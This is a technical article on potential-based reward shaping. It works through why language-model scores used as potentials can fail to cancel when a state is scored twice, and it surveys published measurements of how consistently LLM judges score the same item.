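# Noisy language-model scores as shaping potentials: when the terms stop cancelling

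## How potential-based shaping works, and what it assumes about the score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Potential-based reward shaping tries to speed up learning by adding a small extra reward at every step, equal to the change in a score that estimates how promising the program's situation is. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged, however poor the scores. The proof works because the scores cancel over an attempt. Researchers have recently begun using large language models to produce the score, but a language model can give different numbers for the same situation, depending on the call, the prompt or the wording. The scores can then fail to cancel, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

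### A small task

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and gives a reward, which is often zero. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

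An agent in a locked room has to pick up a key, open a door and step onto a goal square. A simplified version of this puzzle has four states (start, key in hand, door open, goal), with one action leading from each to the next. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Work on shaping usually discounts that sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after the first one by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The discounted sum is called the return. With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects its reward of 1 on the third move, two steps after the first, for a return of 0.99² = 0.9801. An agent that picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again needs two more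 moves and gets 0.99⁴ = 0.9606, so the optimal policy is to go straight to the goal.

The agent has trouble finding that out because this reward is sparse. As Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, all unsuccessful attempts have the same total, so the agent has no guidance until it reaches the goal by luck. That takes a while in a real grid, where each of the four states covers many positions. For a six-by-six version of the key-and-door puzzle, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, cite a typical training time of around 500,000 steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

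### Bonuses invite loops

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for progress along the way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this on an agent learning to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

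Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, gives a toy example with four states in a row before a goal worth 100. Each move earns −1, and there is no discounting. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns 1. By repeating the pair forever, the agent can collect more than the goal is worth. Klassen fixes this by giving the four states scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and replacing the bonus with the change in score. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so the pair earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

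The same problem arises when a language model designs the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes model-generated rewards that are not score differences, and acknowledges that they carry no guarantee about the optimal policy. Bonuses that recur at every step cause the most trouble, because they can make prolonging an episode more rewarding than finishing it. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate in this way, but it can still change which route the agent takes.

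### The sum that cancels

Call the score of a state s its potential, Φ(s). When the agent moves from one state to the next, potential-based shaping adds this term to the ordinary reward:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

For each move, the shaping reward therefore adds the score of the state the agent enters (the arrival score), discounted by one step, and subtracts the score of the state it leaves (the departure score). Except at the two ends of an episode, every state the agent passes through contributes one arrival score and one departure score.

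Write s_0, s_1, s_2 and s_3 for the states on a three-move path. The shaping terms, each discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)]

Multiply out the brackets:

γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) + γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1) + γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s_2). Strike them out and two terms remain:

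γ³Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_0)

A path of T moves works the same way. The income from entering each intermediate state matches the charge for leaving it, discount included, and the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Mathematicians call this telescoping. Müller and Kudenko note that in tasks that end, the final score Φ(s_T) must be zero for the optimal policies to stay the same. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as T grows, provided the scores are bounded. Either way, the agent's total from shaping is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where it started.

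In the locked room, for example, the start could have a score of 0.2, holding the key 0.5, the open door 0.8 and the goal 0.

| Move | 0.99 × arrival score | Departure score | Shaping term | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start → key in hand | 0.495 | 0.2 | 0.295 | 0.2950 |
| Key in hand → door open | 0.792 | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.2891 |
| Door open → goal | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.7841 |
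| Total | | | | −0.2000 |

The agent is now rewarded for picking up the key and for opening the door, which gives it the guidance it lacked. The last move subtracts the total of those rewards and a further 0.2, so the return is 0.9801 − 0.2 = 0.7801.

If the agent instead drops the key and picks it up again, the drop adds a shaping term of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.302, and the second pickup adds another 0.295. The five discounted terms again add up to −0.2, so the return is 0.9606 − 0.2 = 0.7606. The detour lowers the return by 0.0195, just as it did without shaping.

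*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that single moves around a loop can earn plenty of shaping reward, contrary to the common claim that a loop earns none. Telescoping only prevents the agent from increasing its total return by going around the loop, which is enough to solve the bicycle problem.

### The theorem and its converse

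In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell used this cancellation to prove that adding a shaping term built from any potential Φ to the reward of any Markov decision process does not change the set of optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance.

Klassen's slides give the proof, which is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Let R be the reward for that action, s′ the state it leads to and a′ the action the agent takes there. Then

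Q(s, a) = average of [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ and the average over the states s′ that might come next. This is the Bellman equation, and it pins down the optimal values. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the square brackets add up to the shaped reward, and Q − Φ replaces Q throughout. So the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose optimal values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

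Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), which does not depend on the action, so it cannot reorder the actions. An agent holding the key can open the door, which is worth 0.99, or drop the key, which is worth 0.9703 if it acts optimally afterwards. If Φ(s) = 0.5, those values become 0.49 and 0.4703, and opening the door is still better by the same margin. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original.

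None of this requires a good Φ. A good Φ helps the agent learn faster, and the ideal one equals the best return available from each state, because the optimal values in the shaped task are then all zero and there is very little left to learn. A bad Φ is like a bad starting guess, which the agent can correct with enough experience. For the simplest algorithms, this is almost literally true. Bahrpeyma recounts Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that an agent learning a table of action values with shaping behaves like an unshaped agent whose table starts out filled with the values of Φ, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing values within a state, as most simple agents do.

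In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than a potential-based bonus may lead to a suboptimal policy, with the trivial exception of rescaling all the rewards by a positive linear transformation. A bonus of some other form may still do no damage in a particular environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, from 2025, call the result a partial converse because it rests on a technical assumption about the environment's transitions. They also trace the positive half of the theorem back to Porteus in 1975. Devlin and Kudenko extended that half in 2012, under certain conditions, to potentials that change over time.

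The potential form is therefore the natural choice for a designer who does not know the environment in advance. The designer still needs a potential, and writing one by hand takes expert knowledge of the task.

### A language model as the source of the score

Language models look attractive here because their training text includes a great deal about keys and doors, and they can score progress without special training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) restates the invariance theorem to support rewards derived from such scores, and Hounwanou and colleagues base their whole framework on the theorem.

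In their procedure, a program called a captioner turns the current state into a short text, such as "the agent holds a key and faces a locked door". A scoring prompt combines that text with a goal, such as "open the door", and instructs the model to estimate how close the agent is to completing the goal and output only a number between 0 and 1. The software forces any value outside that range into it, then multiplies the value by a constant, c, which sets the strength of the shaping. The result is Φ.

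Hounwanou and colleagues then use the same telescoping argument to prove that shaping with any bounded function Φ of the state and the goal preserves the optimal policies. They conclude that the model's score can be arbitrarily wrong at any individual state without changing which policies are optimal. Systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka lack this guarantee because a language model writes their reward function as program code, and a mistake in that code can change which policies are optimal.

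Suppose that, in the locked-room example, the model scores holding the key at 0.1, where 0.5 would be sensible. Picking up the key now earns −0.101, so the agent is penalized for its first correct move. Opening the door earns 0.692, and the last move earns −0.8 as before. The three discounted terms sum to −0.2, the same total as with the sensible score. The agent may take longer to discover that the key is worth having, but the best policy is unchanged.

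Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the proposition numerically, on a task with three states. Going forward twice ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, while staying put gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy goes forward both times and has a value of 0.9. They compared all four deterministic policies under four potentials. The first was zero everywhere, the second was one everywhere, the third had its sign flipped, and the fourth was adversarial, with scores 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. Going forward twice remained the best policy under all four, with values of 0.9, 0.71, 1.4 and −5.05 respectively.

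This check of the algebra is sound apart from one error. The 0.71 equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so the end state kept its score of 1 when it should have been set to zero, which would have given −0.1. The error is harmless here because the extra 0.81 favours finishing, which was already the best choice. A larger limitation is that all four potentials were fixed tables, so a state's score, however absurd, was the same on every visit.

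Hounwanou and colleagues' evidence for shaping consists of the proof and the three-state check. A training run with a live model would have tested more, but their pilot on the six-by-six key-and-door puzzle set c to zero, which switches the shaping off. The language model, a version of Qwen-2.5 running on an ordinary processor, wrote plans for the agent but did no scoring. They ran plain PPO and their hybrid agent three times each, for 30,000 steps per run. The hybrid succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and plain PPO in 28.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Shaping would have needed roughly two model calls per step, or about 60,000 per run, and they estimated that training would have taken weeks.

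The telescoping argument and the Bellman proof both assume that Φ is a function, meaning that it gives the same number every time it is applied to the same state and goal. The notation makes this assumption easy to miss. In the telescoping sum, the term added on entering a state cancels the term subtracted on leaving it only if the two scores are equal. The Bellman proof adds γΦ(s′) in one place and subtracts it in another, which is valid only if both are the same number.

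Hounwanou and colleagues assume that the captioner is deterministic, so that the same state always yields the same text, but they don't assume this of the model that reads the text. The only noise they mention among the limitations is noise that pushes the score out of bounds. A score that varies between 0.4 and 0.6 for the same state never comes near the bounds, but it still isn't a function of the state. They write that shaping "enables safe use of imperfect or noisy LLM feedback". As it stands, their proposition supports this claim for imperfect feedback but not for noisy feedback.

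With the estimated two calls per step, the model would score a state once when the agent enters it and again when the agent leaves it on the next move, sometimes with a different goal in the prompt. If the model gives holding the key 0.1 both times, the score is badly wrong but the optimal policy doesn't change. If it gives 0.5 on arrival and 0.4 on departure, either score would be reasonable on its own, but the term subtracted on departure no longer cancels the one added on arrival.

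## How much a language model's score for the same state varies

A state's arrival and departure scores can differ by chance or because the two prompts described the state in different words. The chance variation changes from call to call, while a particular wording has the same effect each time it is used. Researchers have measured both, mostly in language models used as judges to grade other models' answers.

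### Three parts of a score

A single score is the sum of three parts:

score = mean potential + phrasing effect + scoring noise

The mean potential, Φ̄(s), is the average score the model would give state s over many calls, across all the wordings the system uses. The phrasing effect is the difference between that average and the average for one wording or format. Scoring noise is the remaining variation. Its size, σ, is the standard deviation of repeated scores when the state, wording, model and settings all stay fixed.

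Measuring any of these requires repeated calls. Suppose a model scores "the agent holds a key and faces a locked door" 25 times, with an average of 0.53, and "the door ahead is locked and the agent has its key" 25 times, with an average of 0.47. If the system uses the two wordings equally often, the mean potential is 0.50 and the phrasing effects are +0.03 and −0.03. With σ = 0.1, each average has a standard error of 0.1/√25 = 0.02, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.028. The observed difference of 0.06 is about twice that, so the wording probably matters. With one call per wording, the standard error of the difference would be 0.14, far too large to detect a difference of 0.06.

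A score can also be stable but far from what the state is worth, like the constant 0.1 for holding the key. Such a score has no scoring noise or phrasing effect. Its error is all in the mean potential, so the shaping terms still cancel.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 short answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine human annotators agreed closely with one another on these answers, but their average score had a correlation of only 0.275 with LLaMA's score and 0.340 with Qwen's. LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. If LLaMA's scores were used as a shaping potential, the terms would nearly always cancel, but the scores would be a poor guide.

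LLaMA's average standard deviation was 0.28 points, all of it from the eight answers whose scores changed. For those eight, the standard deviation must have averaged about 10 points. LLaMA's noise therefore consists of rare, large jumps, and an agent might visit one of the affected states thousands of times.

### Repeated scores of the same item

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran many more repeats with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The test used 29 questions with two good answers each. Each model scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, and also chose the better answer in each pair 50 times. Both models ran at the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.

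The scores are the closer match to a potential. Their standard deviation within a question was about 0.60 points, or 0.067 when rescaled from 0 to 1. That is probably a little high as an average, because Yagubyan pooled the two judges and so seems to have counted some of the disagreement between them as noise. On the other hand, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the scores little room to rise.

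The choices between answers look much less stable. On average, 13.6% of a question's trials went against its majority verdict, a share that Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. These figures can't replace σ, because the two answers' average scores typically differed by less than 0.4 points, so a little noise was enough to change the winner. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some flips come from the order.

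At temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable word, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 questions, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's servers run the model.

Newer judges seem to score more consistently. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found low self-consistency under identical prompts and settings, but the problem was smaller in newer, larger models. In *ReFigBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. The standard deviation of a task's score averaged between 3.0 and 3.8 points, apparently out of 100, which is about half Yagubyan's figure after rescaling.

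| Judge | Items | Repeats | Standard deviation of repeated scores | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Two answers to each of 29 questions | 50 | 0.60 on a scale of 1–10 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 reconstructed figures | 3 | 3.0–3.8, apparently out of 100 | 0.030–0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 short answers | 3 | 0.40 out of 100 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 300 short answers | 3 | 0.28 out of 100 | 0.003 |

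A σ of 0.1 is higher than every average in the table, so it overstates the noise for a typical item, but it is about right for the eight answers on which LLaMA's score jumped.

Judges also scored consistently in other tests at temperature zero. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs, and raising the temperature to 0.3 changed little. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 models with three prompts each and found at least 95.5% agreement over five runs for every combination of model and prompt. Agreement was about equally high under all three prompts, but it measures only the noise within each prompt, and different prompts could still consistently produce different verdicts.

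### Why a stable average is weak evidence

The most reassuring results are for averages over many items, which varied little between runs. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same replies to multi-turn conversations three times, on a scale of 1 to 5. For replies by GPT-4.1, the average scores had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.027 points over the three runs. In *VeriWeb* (2025), two OpenAI judges each repeated an evaluation eight times, and the completion rates had a standard deviation of at most about one percentage point.

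Ranking models on a benchmark requires stable averages, but σ can hardly be estimated from them, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. If each score had a standard deviation of half a point, or 0.125 on a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an average over 1,000 conversations would be only 0.5/√1000 = 0.016 points. The stability that Liu and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with both noisy and almost noiseless individual scores.

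*ListQA* (2026) reports how much both average and individual scores varied across the same runs. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded 9,045 answers from each of three systems five times at a temperature of 0.7. No system's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet between 10% and 14% of the individual answers changed score at least once. The variation in individual scores is more relevant to shaping, which adds up individual scores. Still, at least 86% of the answers received the same score all five times, even with the temperature well above zero.

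### Intraclass correlation

Many studies report an intraclass correlation instead of σ. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + σ²)

An intraclass correlation of 1 means that none of the variance in scores is noise, and 0 means that all of it is. Yagubyan found 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up roughly 42% and 23% of the variance. *ReFigBench* reports values from 0.78 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to an astrodynamics problem five times each. The average of the five scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.937, equivalent to about 0.75 for a single score.

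The intraclass correlation depends on the states being scored as well as on the judge. Three states with mean potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a between-state variance of 0.09, so if σ is 0.1, the intraclass correlation is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. For three neighbouring states at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the between-state variance is 0.0025, and the intraclass correlation falls to 0.2 with the same σ.

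*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with a related coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of responses gave a coefficient of 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same responses gave 0.5231, so the coefficient mostly measured the responses. An intraclass correlation from essay grading therefore can't predict the one for states in a key-and-door puzzle. A correlation measured on the puzzle's own states would show how well the scores separate the states the agent moves between.

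### Wording, order and format

To test the effect of the prompt, Yagubyan rewrote the judging instructions in a different style with the same meaning, and ran both versions 20 times on ten of the questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%). Noise under the two prompts should have changed only about one, since a majority of 20 trials matched the 50-trial verdict about 97% of the time. The other changes seem to come from the phrasing, although the second prompt also asked for step-by-step evaluation, which is more than a change of style.

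In shaping, the instructions usually stay fixed and the description of the state changes. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They took 300 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply, had a model rewrite each reply in ten ways, and asked six language-model judges yes-or-no questions about every version. A judge's verdicts on whether a reply explained its decision agreed across versions of that reply only 64% to 78% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Flash also judged one English reply safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, though the English version lacked them too.

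High agreement can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts agreed across rewrites 98.9% of the time, but it called nearly everything safe, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The results also don't isolate the effect of phrasing, because some rewrites made the reply more cautious or more enthusiastic, which could justify a different verdict. The judges ran at default temperatures, and without repeated verdicts on the same text, we can't subtract the sampling noise.

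A model's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the material. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini-2.5-Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of the pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When all the answers came from one model, and so were closer in quality, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. Human annotators disagreed more often than Gemini did, on 14.5% and 33.2% of the pairs, but a different person judged each order.

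Those rates include some ordinary noise, and order only matters for shaping if a prompt shows two states side by side or a caption lists the same facts in varying order. The jump on close answers is more worrying, because successive states in an episode are usually very similar. Contradictions fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote one set of criteria per question and reused it for every pair. A scoring prompt that lets the model decide each time what counts as progress loses that benefit. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test for tool-using agents in which the judge writes new criteria for every run. Over 23 runs of one setup, success rates ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though the agent's own behaviour varied too.

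Changing the answer format can also change the verdict. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example with two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when it had to choose between similar and dissimilar. The conflict is mild, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale.

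To find the cause, Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components drove the answers in five open models. Ratings and yes-or-no answers relied on a shared group of components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each format. The researchers then copied the shared group's activity from a prompt with a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, the same intervention worked on one task but almost never on the other four.

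They conclude that a stable internal judgement passes through fragile, format-specific output stages. The evidence is strong in Qwen2.5-7B but much weaker in other models, because a failed transfer could also mean that the judgement itself differs between formats. Either way, a format effect does not disrupt the cancellation of shaping terms if every call uses the same format, because the effect then becomes part of the mean potential. The same is true of wording, unless the agent can influence the text and learn which phrases score well.

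### What a coarse scale hides

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that an integer scale can lose information, because two different judgements can produce the same score. For example, a model might give one state a 60% probability of a 3 and a 40% probability of a 4, and another state 60% for a 3 and 40% for a 2. The most probable score is 3 for both, although the average scores are 3.4 and 2.6. If the software always takes the most probable score, the agent gets no credit for moving from the second state to the first.

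If the software samples a score instead, the first state gets sometimes 3 and sometimes 4. On a five-point scale rescaled to 0–1, these scores differ by 0.25, and σ is about 0.12. A state for which the model puts nearly all its probability on 3 would get the same score almost every time. A coarse scale can make most states look perfectly stable and a few look very noisy, so the share of identical scores on a five-point scale is weak evidence of how much scores would vary on a scale of 0 to 100.

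As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this lowered the rate of conflict between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%. Some of that improvement follows from the definition of a conflict, because two equal scores count as one whenever the comparison picks a winner, and a finer scale produces fewer equal scores.

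### From finished answers to unfinished states

Nearly all of these judges graded finished work, which already contains the evidence for a good or bad score. A potential is closer to a forecast. *AgentPRM* (2025), which trains a model to score the steps of language-model agents, defines the value of a state as the expected chance of success from there. That chance depends on what the agent does next, which a caption such as "the agent holds a key" does not describe. A model's scores might therefore vary more for states than for finished answers. Scores for half-finished tasks also tend to fall in the middle of the scale, where they can move in both directions.

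There are also reasons to expect less noise. A caption of a grid puzzle is short and factual, while the answers in these studies were often long and open to interpretation. In Yagubyan's data, questions about knowledge had flip rates below 5%, while coding reached 39% with one judge and reasoning 32% with the other. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) shows a similar pattern in repeated judgements of agents' activity logs. Scores for tool selection and efficient execution were very consistent, with chance-corrected agreement above 0.9, while scores for plan quality were noisier. Whether the agent holds the key resembles the questions that were scored consistently, though how close it is to opening the door may resemble the noisier ones.

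Other tests on agents point to moderate noise. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three recent judges, including GPT 5.4, each assessed agents' handling of risky situations three times at temperature zero. A judge's three verdicts matched in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a judge scored written skills for agents twice. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.76 for whether a skill could be carried out and 0.61 for safety, where many scores were at the maximum. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) comes closest to scoring a potential, since its judge decides at every step of a computer task whether the agent has made progress. However, it compares the judge's verdicts with human labels, so it measures accuracy rather than consistency across repeated runs.

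*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) reports that models tend to score mediocre intermediate steps too high. Its method therefore has the model estimate how much progress each step has made and adds that estimate to the value of the previous state. This works in a search tree, where each state has only one predecessor. In the locked room, an agent can reach the same state directly or after dropping the key and picking it up again. Unless the model's estimates for the extra moves add up to exactly zero, that state gets two different values, even if the model's scores have no noise.

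## Why the scores stop cancelling when a state is scored twice

Let Y_t be the arrival score and X_t the departure score of the state the agent reaches after t moves. The shaping term for its next move is then

γY_{t+1} − X_t

A fixed potential is the special case in which Y_t and X_t are always equal.

### The part that fails to cancel

On a path of three moves, the shaping terms, each discounted to the start, add up to

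[γY_1 − X_0] + γ[γY_2 − X_1] + γ²[γY_3 − X_2]

Multiply out the brackets and put the two scores of each state side by side:

γ³Y_3 − X_0 + γ(Y_1 − X_1) + γ²(Y_2 − X_2)

The first two terms also survive with a fixed potential. The other two would be zero if each state's scores matched. For a path of T moves, the total is

γ^T Y_T − X_0 + Σ γ^t (Y_t − X_t)

where Σ stands for the sum over t = 1, 2, …, T − 1. This sum is the leftover. It covers every state between the first and the last, and each one raises the agent's return if its arrival score is higher than its departure score, and lowers the return if it is the other way round.

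The first and last states are each scored only once. The agent never leaves the last state, whose arrival score Y_T is set to zero throughout this section. It never enters the first state, so only the departure score X_0 counts there. X_0 may vary between episodes, but it is subtracted from the return whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect how actions compare.

### Three scoring rules

Whether the leftover is zero depends on when the software calls the model. With one score per state, the software scores each state once and uses that number on every visit. With one score per visit, it scores a state each time the agent arrives and keeps the number until the agent leaves. With a fresh score per call, it scores the state on arrival and again on departure.

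The difference between the first two rules matters only if the agent returns to a state. Suppose the agent in the locked room picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, opens the door and reaches the goal. Each cell in this table gives the arrival score, then the departure score.

| State | One score per state | One score per visit | Fresh score per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – / 0.20 | – / 0.20 | – / 0.20 |
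| Key in hand | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Key dropped (start again) | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.25 |
| Key in hand again | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Door open | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Goal | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| Leftover | 0 | 0 | 0.2921 |
| Total from shaping | −0.2000 | −0.2000 | 0.0921 |

With one score per visit, holding the key scores 0.60 the first time and 0.55 the second, and the total is still −0.2. The shaping terms add each visit's score when the agent arrives and subtract the same score when it leaves, so the difference between the two scores doesn't affect the total.

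When each call produces a fresh score, the leftover is 0.99 × 0.15 − 0.9801 × 0.10 + 0.9703 × 0.15 + 0.9606 × 0.10 = 0.2921. No state's two scores differ by more than 0.15, yet the leftover is 15 times the 0.0195 of return lost to the detour. The return for the episode with the detour is 0.9606 + 0.0921 = 1.0527, compared with 0.7801 for going straight to the goal with matching scores. Other draws could just as easily have made the leftover −0.29. This example doesn't show whether such errors average out over many episodes.

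### A published procedure with mismatched scores

The procedure by Hounwanou and colleagues calls the model twice per step and appears to use a fresh score each time. It would produce a leftover even with a noise-free model, because it breaks the task into subgoals and scores both states of a move against the subgoal in force during that move. When the agent picks up the key, the software scores the new state against "pick up the key", and a sensible model returns something close to 1. The subgoal then changes to "open the door", and on the next move the software scores the same state against the new subgoal, perhaps at 0.3. The shaping terms add about 1 for that state and then subtract only 0.3, so the agent keeps about 0.7 before discounting, and no later term removes it.

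The paper's proof of policy invariance has another gap, separate from the one about noise. In its combined problem, a state is a pair made up of a situation s and a subgoal g. If a move leads to situation s′ and subgoal g′, the shaping term that cancels is γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The paper instead uses γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), which is the same only while the subgoal doesn't change. When it does change, the agent can gain from a route that completes more subgoals, even if that route is worse for the task. A simple fix is to determine the next subgoal first and score the new situation against it.

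Their pilot could not have exposed the problem, because shaping was off and the agent completed no subgoals in any of the three runs. The planner wrote steps such as "Move down to reach the wall", which never matched the phrases the completion check searched for.

### How large the leftover gets

Suppose the software uses the same wording and settings for every call, and the errors of different calls are independent. The two scores of a state then have the same mean, which cancels in Y_t − X_t, and each has variance σ². The variance of their difference is 2σ². Discounting multiplies the difference by γ^t, and so its variance by γ^{2t}. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives

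variance of the leftover = 2σ² (γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^{2(T−1)})

Without discounting (γ = 1), and with σ = 0.1 and 100 intermediate states, the variance is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. The standard deviation is about 1.41, which is larger than the task reward of 1.

With γ = 0.99, the series in brackets approaches 0.9801/0.0199 = 49.25 as the path gets longer. The variance therefore never exceeds 0.985, and the standard deviation levels off at about 0.99. Discounting also shrinks the goal reward, though, and on long paths it shrinks the reward much more than the noise:

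| Intermediate states | Standard deviation of leftover, γ = 1 | Standard deviation of leftover, γ = 0.99 | Value at the start of a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The noise is a minor problem in the locked room, which has two intermediate states, but with 100 states its standard deviation is two and a half times the discounted reward.

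All these standard deviations are proportional to σ. On an endless run with γ = 0.99, the leftover's standard deviation is about ten times σ. It would be about 0.67 with Yagubyan's figure of 0.067 for two older OpenAI judges, and 0.30 to 0.38 with the 0.030 to 0.038 measured for GPT-5.4.

When a few states are much noisier than the rest, averaging their standard deviations with the others underestimates the leftover. LLaMA-3-8B's average standard deviation was only 0.003, which would give a leftover of about 0.03. But all of its noise came from 8 answers out of 300, with standard deviations averaging about 0.1. Variances add, so the calculation should average σ² instead of σ. That average is at least (8/300) × 0.01 = 0.00027, equivalent to a σ of 0.016, so an agent that met such states in the same proportion would have a leftover with a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the first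 estimate. The leftover would be exactly zero on most short paths and large on a few.

Lowering c, the constant that sets the strength of the shaping, reduces the leftover noise and the guidance by the same factor, so the guidance is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

### A potential that never settles

The shaping terms can still cancel completely when the score changes, as the middle column of the locked-room table shows. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this in general in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Earlier proofs had assumed a fixed potential. Agents in some existing systems had already learned good policies with potentials that were not guaranteed to converge, although a common view was that a changing potential had to converge before the agent could.

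To explain this, they gave the potential a second argument, time, and wrote the shaping term as

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

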